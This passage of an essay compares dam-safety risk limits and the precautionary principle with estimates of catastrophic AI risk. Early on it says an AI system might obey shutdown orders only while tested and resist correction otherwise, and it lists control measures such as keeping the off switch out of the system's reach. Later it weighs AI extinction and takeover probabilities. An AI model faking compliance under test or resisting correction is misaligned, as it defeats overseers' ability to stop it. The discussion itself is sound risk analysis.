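| A clean version survives | Restore the old model and the data on separate machines | The damage may be older than the oldest backup |
| The people affected find out | Send a test warning and time the reply | The company may decide not to report a real incident |
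| The responders' tools still work | Run a drill without the AI system or the network it uses | Other tools may depend on the same supplier |
| The harm is reversible | List every action the system can take and require human approval for the permanent ones | The system may reach something that isn't on the list |
| The system accepts correction | Test whether it obeys orders to stop | It may behave differently when it isn't in a test |

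A drill would probably have exposed the shutdown fault in September, and a test email would have shown that Services Australia read that inbox only once a day. Both checks take little effort, but they have to be repeated because an operator may change the model, its tools or its permissions, and the staff who knew how to work without the model may leave.

Tests can't prove that a system will accept correction, because a capable system that intended to resist would have a reason to obey while people were testing it. An operator can make recovery depend less on the system's cooperation by keeping its weights on few machines, keeping the off switch out of its reach, and training people to work without the system. Each of these gets harder as more organizations rely on the system. If a hospital can't treat patients without it, switching it off also does harm, and staff may hesitate until it is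 too late to contain the failure.

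## Deciding how much risk of failure to accept

Drills, backups and off switches reduce the risk from a failure but never remove it, so somebody has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Dam owners set a limit on the yearly chance that a dam fails, and the limit is lower for dams whose failure would kill more people.

### The chart of probability against deaths

Engineers compare a dam with the limit on a chart of yearly probability against number of deaths, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. Suppose a dam has a yearly chance of 4 in 100,000 of failing by day and killing 20 people, and 1 in 100,000 of failing at night and killing 300. An f–N chart shows these as two points. An F–N chart shows the chance of N *or more* deaths, so its curve is at 5 in 100,000 up to 20 deaths, then at 1 in 100,000 up to 300. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection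 Guidelines* (2022), the US Army Corps of Engineers uses F–N charts, but the Bureau uses only f–N charts because it thinks F–N charts add no information.

The Bureau's limit on a dam's yearly probability of failure depends on how many people the failure would kill. For up to 10 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10,000. From 10 to 1,000 deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of deaths must be at most 0.001. Above 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a million, however many people would die.

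| Deaths if the dam fails | Limit on the yearly chance of failure | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |

To justify the first part, the Bureau points out that the average American had about a 0.9% chance of dying from any cause in 2019. Living below a dam at the limit adds at most about a ninetieth of that. But older people raise the average, so the same addition is proportionally much larger for a child. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also uses a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the people most at risk from its levees.

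Under the second part, dams that could kill many people must meet a higher standard. The third part is about money, since the Bureau expects further improvements below one in a million to cost too much for what they achieve and to compete for funds with repairs to dams that are far more likely to fail.

The Bureau of Reclamation treats the line as the point where the case for action gets stronger, not as an automatic trigger for repairs. Its engineers can argue for leaving a dam above the line unrepaired or for improving one below it. They also look for cheap improvements at every dam, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle would not call for rebuilding a whole spillway to cut the risk from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. Isabella Dam in California did not meet the Army Corps's guidelines. *Isabella Lake Dam Safety Modification Project, Final EIS* (U.S.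 Army Corps of Engineers, 2012) describes the plan the Corps chose, which included a new filter and drain and raised the main dam by about 16 feet.

The chart leaves out incidents in which nobody dies. In 2017 the spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke up, though the dam did not fail. More than 180,000 people had to evacuate, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Bureau has since begun to assess such incidents separately, but it sets no numerical limit for them.

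### Where Teton would have stood

Placing a dam on the chart takes a failure rate and a death toll. The Bureau of Reclamation has counted one failure in about 13,910 dam-years at its own dams, or 7.2 in 100,000 a year. If Teton had that average rate, its position would depend on which of the earlier death tolls we use:

| Deaths at Teton | Limit per year | Teton's assumed rate compared with the limit |
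|---|---|---|
| 11 (the actual toll) | 9.1 in 100,000 | 0.8 times |
| 106 (estimate with warning) | 0.94 in 100,000 | 7.6 times |
| 960 (estimate without warning) | 0.10 in 100,000 | 69 times |

The same dam could therefore be slightly below the limit or far above it, depending on whether people downstream got a warning.

The failure rate is just as uncertain. Because the record contains only one failure, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 in a million to 4 in 10,000. An average is also a poor guide to a dam that is filling for the first time, as Teton was. The American failure rate for dams in their first five years is 18 times the Bureau's basic limit, though that rate includes minor releases.

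Old records can be misleading too. *Floods and Reservoir Safety Integration*, a study for Defra, the British environment department, lists 14 fatal dam failures between 1799 and 1925. It considers this record of little use for judging today's dams because all the dams that failed had gross engineering defects. Standards have changed greatly since then. At Woodhead Dam, near Manchester, the flood that the spillway had to handle rose from 28 cubic metres per second in 1847 to 550 in 1986.

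For these reasons, the Bureau of Reclamation mostly relies on expert judgement. Its engineers describe a possible failure as a chain of events, estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it, and multiply:

P = P(E₁) · P(E₂ given E₁) · … · P(Eₙ given all the earlier events)

Suppose a lake has a 1% chance each year of reaching a dangerous level. If it does, there is a 5% chance that water starts to erode soil inside the dam, a 50% chance that no filter catches the soil, a 50% chance that the erosion continues, a 20% chance that workers fail to stop it and a 50% chance that the dam then breaches. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 80,000 chance each year that the dam breaches this way. The engineers usually start each estimate at 50%, or at a frequency from past cases, and move it up or down as they list the evidence.

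The Bureau says an error of a factor of two or three in the numbers should rarely change a decision. But errors in the estimated probabilities of the steps multiply if they all go in the same direction. If each of the five judged steps in the example were twice as likely as estimated, the dam would be 32 times as likely to fail, which would put it at four times the basic limit.

### What an upper limit does to the average

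Expected deaths also depend on the largest possible toll, especially if the distribution has a heavy tail. Suppose each failure kills at least one person, and the chance that it kills at least x people is

P(X ≥ x) = x^(−0.8)

The 0.8 is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The value here is only an illustration, not an estimate for dams or AI. It means that 16% of failures kill ten or more people, 0.4% kill 1,000 or more and 0.01% kill 100,000 or more. If no failure can kill more than M people, the average toll is approximately

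∫ x · 0.8x^(−1.8) dx, from 1 to M, = 4(M^0.2 − 1)

The average is 36 deaths for M = 100,000 and about 380 for M = 8 billion, which is roughly everyone alive. Without a limit, the average is infinite.

Raising the limit from 100,000 to 8 billion makes the average ten times as large but affects only one failure in 10,000. A record of 1,000 failures would have about a 90% chance of containing no affected failures, so an analyst couldn't use it to tell which average was right. The limit has to be based on other information, such as the number of people living below the dam.

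The exponent determines how much this matters:

| Tail exponent | Average if at most 100,000 can die | Average if at most 8 billion can die | Average without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 89,000 | infinite |
| 0.8 | 36 | 380 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the exponent is above 1, huge failures are rare enough that the average is finite even without a limit on size. If it is 1 or less, each tenfold increase in size adds at least as much to the average as the one before, so the average keeps growing as the largest possible failure gets larger.

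How often we could accept AI failures depends on how many people one failure could kill. To keep expected deaths at 0.001 a year with a power-law exponent of 0.8, failures could happen once in 36,000 years if each could kill at most 100,000 people, but only once in 380,000 years if one could kill everyone. If there were no limit on deaths, no failure rate above zero would be low enough.

### Trying the chart on AI

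The method works for an AI system whose harm has an enforced limit and whose failures are frequent enough to count, such as an agent that can refund at most $10,000 a day. It is hard to apply to advanced AI, because nobody can yet calculate a limit on the harm it could do.

MIRI's reliability engineer puts advanced AI on a risk matrix, a coarser chart that sorts probability and harm into bands. The engineer says the highest risk that oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. NASA allows a much higher risk, up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and choose to go.

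For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the harm and 5–10% as its probability. That was the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, depending on how the question was worded. These values fall far outside any ordinary risk matrix. The engineer thinks extinction is much more likely than the survey suggests, but warns against taking the comparison at face value, because the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, and the matrix leaves out any benefits of AI.

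The engineer also estimates how much two measures could reduce the risk. An international ban on superintelligence might cut it by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. Together, they would lower a 5% risk to between 0.005% and 0.05%. Even the lower figure is about 17 times the three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere that Arthur Compton would accept. According to the engineer, no major AI developer has published an estimate of the risk that would remain after its own safety measures.

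The Bureau of Reclamation's limits are yearly probabilities, so we spread the survey's 5% evenly over 50 years, which gives about 0.1% a year. An older Bureau chart ends at 10,000 deaths, and we can extend it to 8 billion in two ways. If the limit stays at one in a million a year, the AI risk is 1,000 times too high. If the limit keeps falling as the number of deaths rises, it reaches about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and the AI risk is 8 billion times too high.

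Neither version is satisfactory. The Bureau stopped at one in a million because it could spend the money better on other dams, which is no reason to accept the same chance of extinction. The stricter limit is unworkable because nobody could show that any technology has less than a 1 in 8 trillion chance of causing extinction. Under that limit the survey hardly matters, since a probability a million times smaller than the survey's would still be 8,000 times the limit. The decision would depend almost entirely on whether someone considers extinction credible enough to put on the chart.

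The Bureau's probabilities are judgements too, so MIRI's engineer can't be faulted simply for using opinions. But the Bureau asks engineers about single physical events, such as whether a filter will hold back eroding soil, and they can compare their answers with past cases. The survey instead asked for the chance of the final outcome, which has never happened.

It also matters what each limit covers. The Bureau of Reclamation applies its limits to one facility at a time, not to all the dams on a river. Suppose a developer applied them to each of a million copies of an AI model, and each copy had a one in a million chance a year of killing someone. Each copy would be far below the basic limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would be expected to kill one person a year, 1,000 times the 0.001 allowed for a dam. If a shared flaw could make all the copies fail, the limit would have to apply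 to the model as a whole.

### How far the reference class moves the answer

Starting from past events instead of a survey gives a very wide range of answers. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years, and the share of current human resources it would control. His weighted averages for each reference class include these:

| Reference class | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
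|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |

For inventions, the last column is really the chance that a major one transforms society, which he uses as a rough substitute.

Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets probabilities from 5% to 60% for AI control over current human resources, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070. The control figure can't go on a chart of deaths because, as he notes, AI taking over resources could in theory leave humanity better off.

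The extinction figures can go on the chart. Spread over 50 years, they run from 2 in a million to about 0.4% a year. All of them exceed the Bureau's one in a million, by factors ranging from 2 to more than 3,000. A regulator would learn that the risk was too high, but not whether to halve it or cut it by a factor of thousands.

Choices within a single class also matter. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate from inventions depends heavily on the assumption he starts with. With his starting assumption, n harmless inventions give an estimated chance of

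0.5 / (n + 1)

for the next one. Eighty separate inventions would give about 0.6%. If we grouped the same inventions into seven categories, we would get about 6%, although the history would be exactly the same.

### What other industries do

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. The Bureau of Reclamation similarly forbids designers to remove a standard safety feature just to save money, even if the dam's estimated risk would stay below the agency's threshold.

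Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI. In one arrangement they suggest, a developer would map the steps from a hazard to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each is. Independent experts would check the work, and a regulator would compare the results with a limit set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers.

Deciding how much risk to accept from AI is hard today, partly because developers mostly publish tests of what a model can do. These tests measure a source of danger rather than the chance or size of any harm. A score on a hacking test, for example, doesn't show who would use the model, what they would attack or whether they would succeed. Published scenarios usually cover one kind of danger and only some of the steps that lead to harm, and published estimates often leave out how one event changes the chance of another.

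Firm requirements are even harder for AI developers to meet. An engineer can check a dam's drains against a drawing, but developers have no comparable design to check a model's weights against, because the weights come from training. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe.

### A separate rule for harm without a limit

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that some risks don't belong on such a chart at all. They separate local harm, which people can weigh against benefits, from harm that can spread through the whole world and end in ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery. Their argument has four steps:

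1. After an ordinary loss, people can rebuild and later gains can make up for it. After ruin there are no later gains.
2. Small chances of ruin add up when people keep taking them. If the chance is p each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is 99% over a century but only 37% over 10,000 years. Ten such technologies would bring it down to 37% in about 1,000 years.
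3. When harm can spread, the rarest and largest events dominate, so a record without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety.
4. Anyone who proposes an action that could cause global ruin should therefore have to show that it is safe. Until then, nobody should take it, whatever the expected benefits.

A dam failure is local by this test, so the Bureau's method would be appropriate. Taleb and colleagues also considered ordinary risk management suitable for nuclear power accidents, but they wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops because these can spread. Their judgement on crops drew heavy criticism, and it shows how much the limits on a technology depend on whether its harm is classed as local or able to spread.

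The main objection to the rule is that it can forbid anything for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If imagining this were enough, the rule would have stopped the experiment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that strong precautionary rules forbid both acting and not acting, because both carry serious risks. For instance, advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help stop an engineered pandemic.

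Taleb and colleagues expected this complaint and restricted their rule to ruin on a global scale, so it doesn't forbid crossing the road. The rule could still forbid the collider, since the black hole people feared would have destroyed everyone. Physicists answered that fear with evidence. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's particles have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

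A more workable rule would require evidence of that kind only when someone can describe a specific way the catastrophe could happen. But people would then have to judge whether the description is plausible, which brings back the disputed probabilities the rule was supposed to avoid. MIRI's engineer would say AI passes this test, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment speculative, would probably disagree.

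Developers could apply the distinction to individual systems without settling that dispute. They could manage an agent with narrow, enforced permissions by counting its failures, but refuse to run a highly capable agent with open internet access until they had shown a limit on what it could do. They would have to check which kind each agent was, because an agent that seems confined may have internet access, as Anthropic's test agents did.
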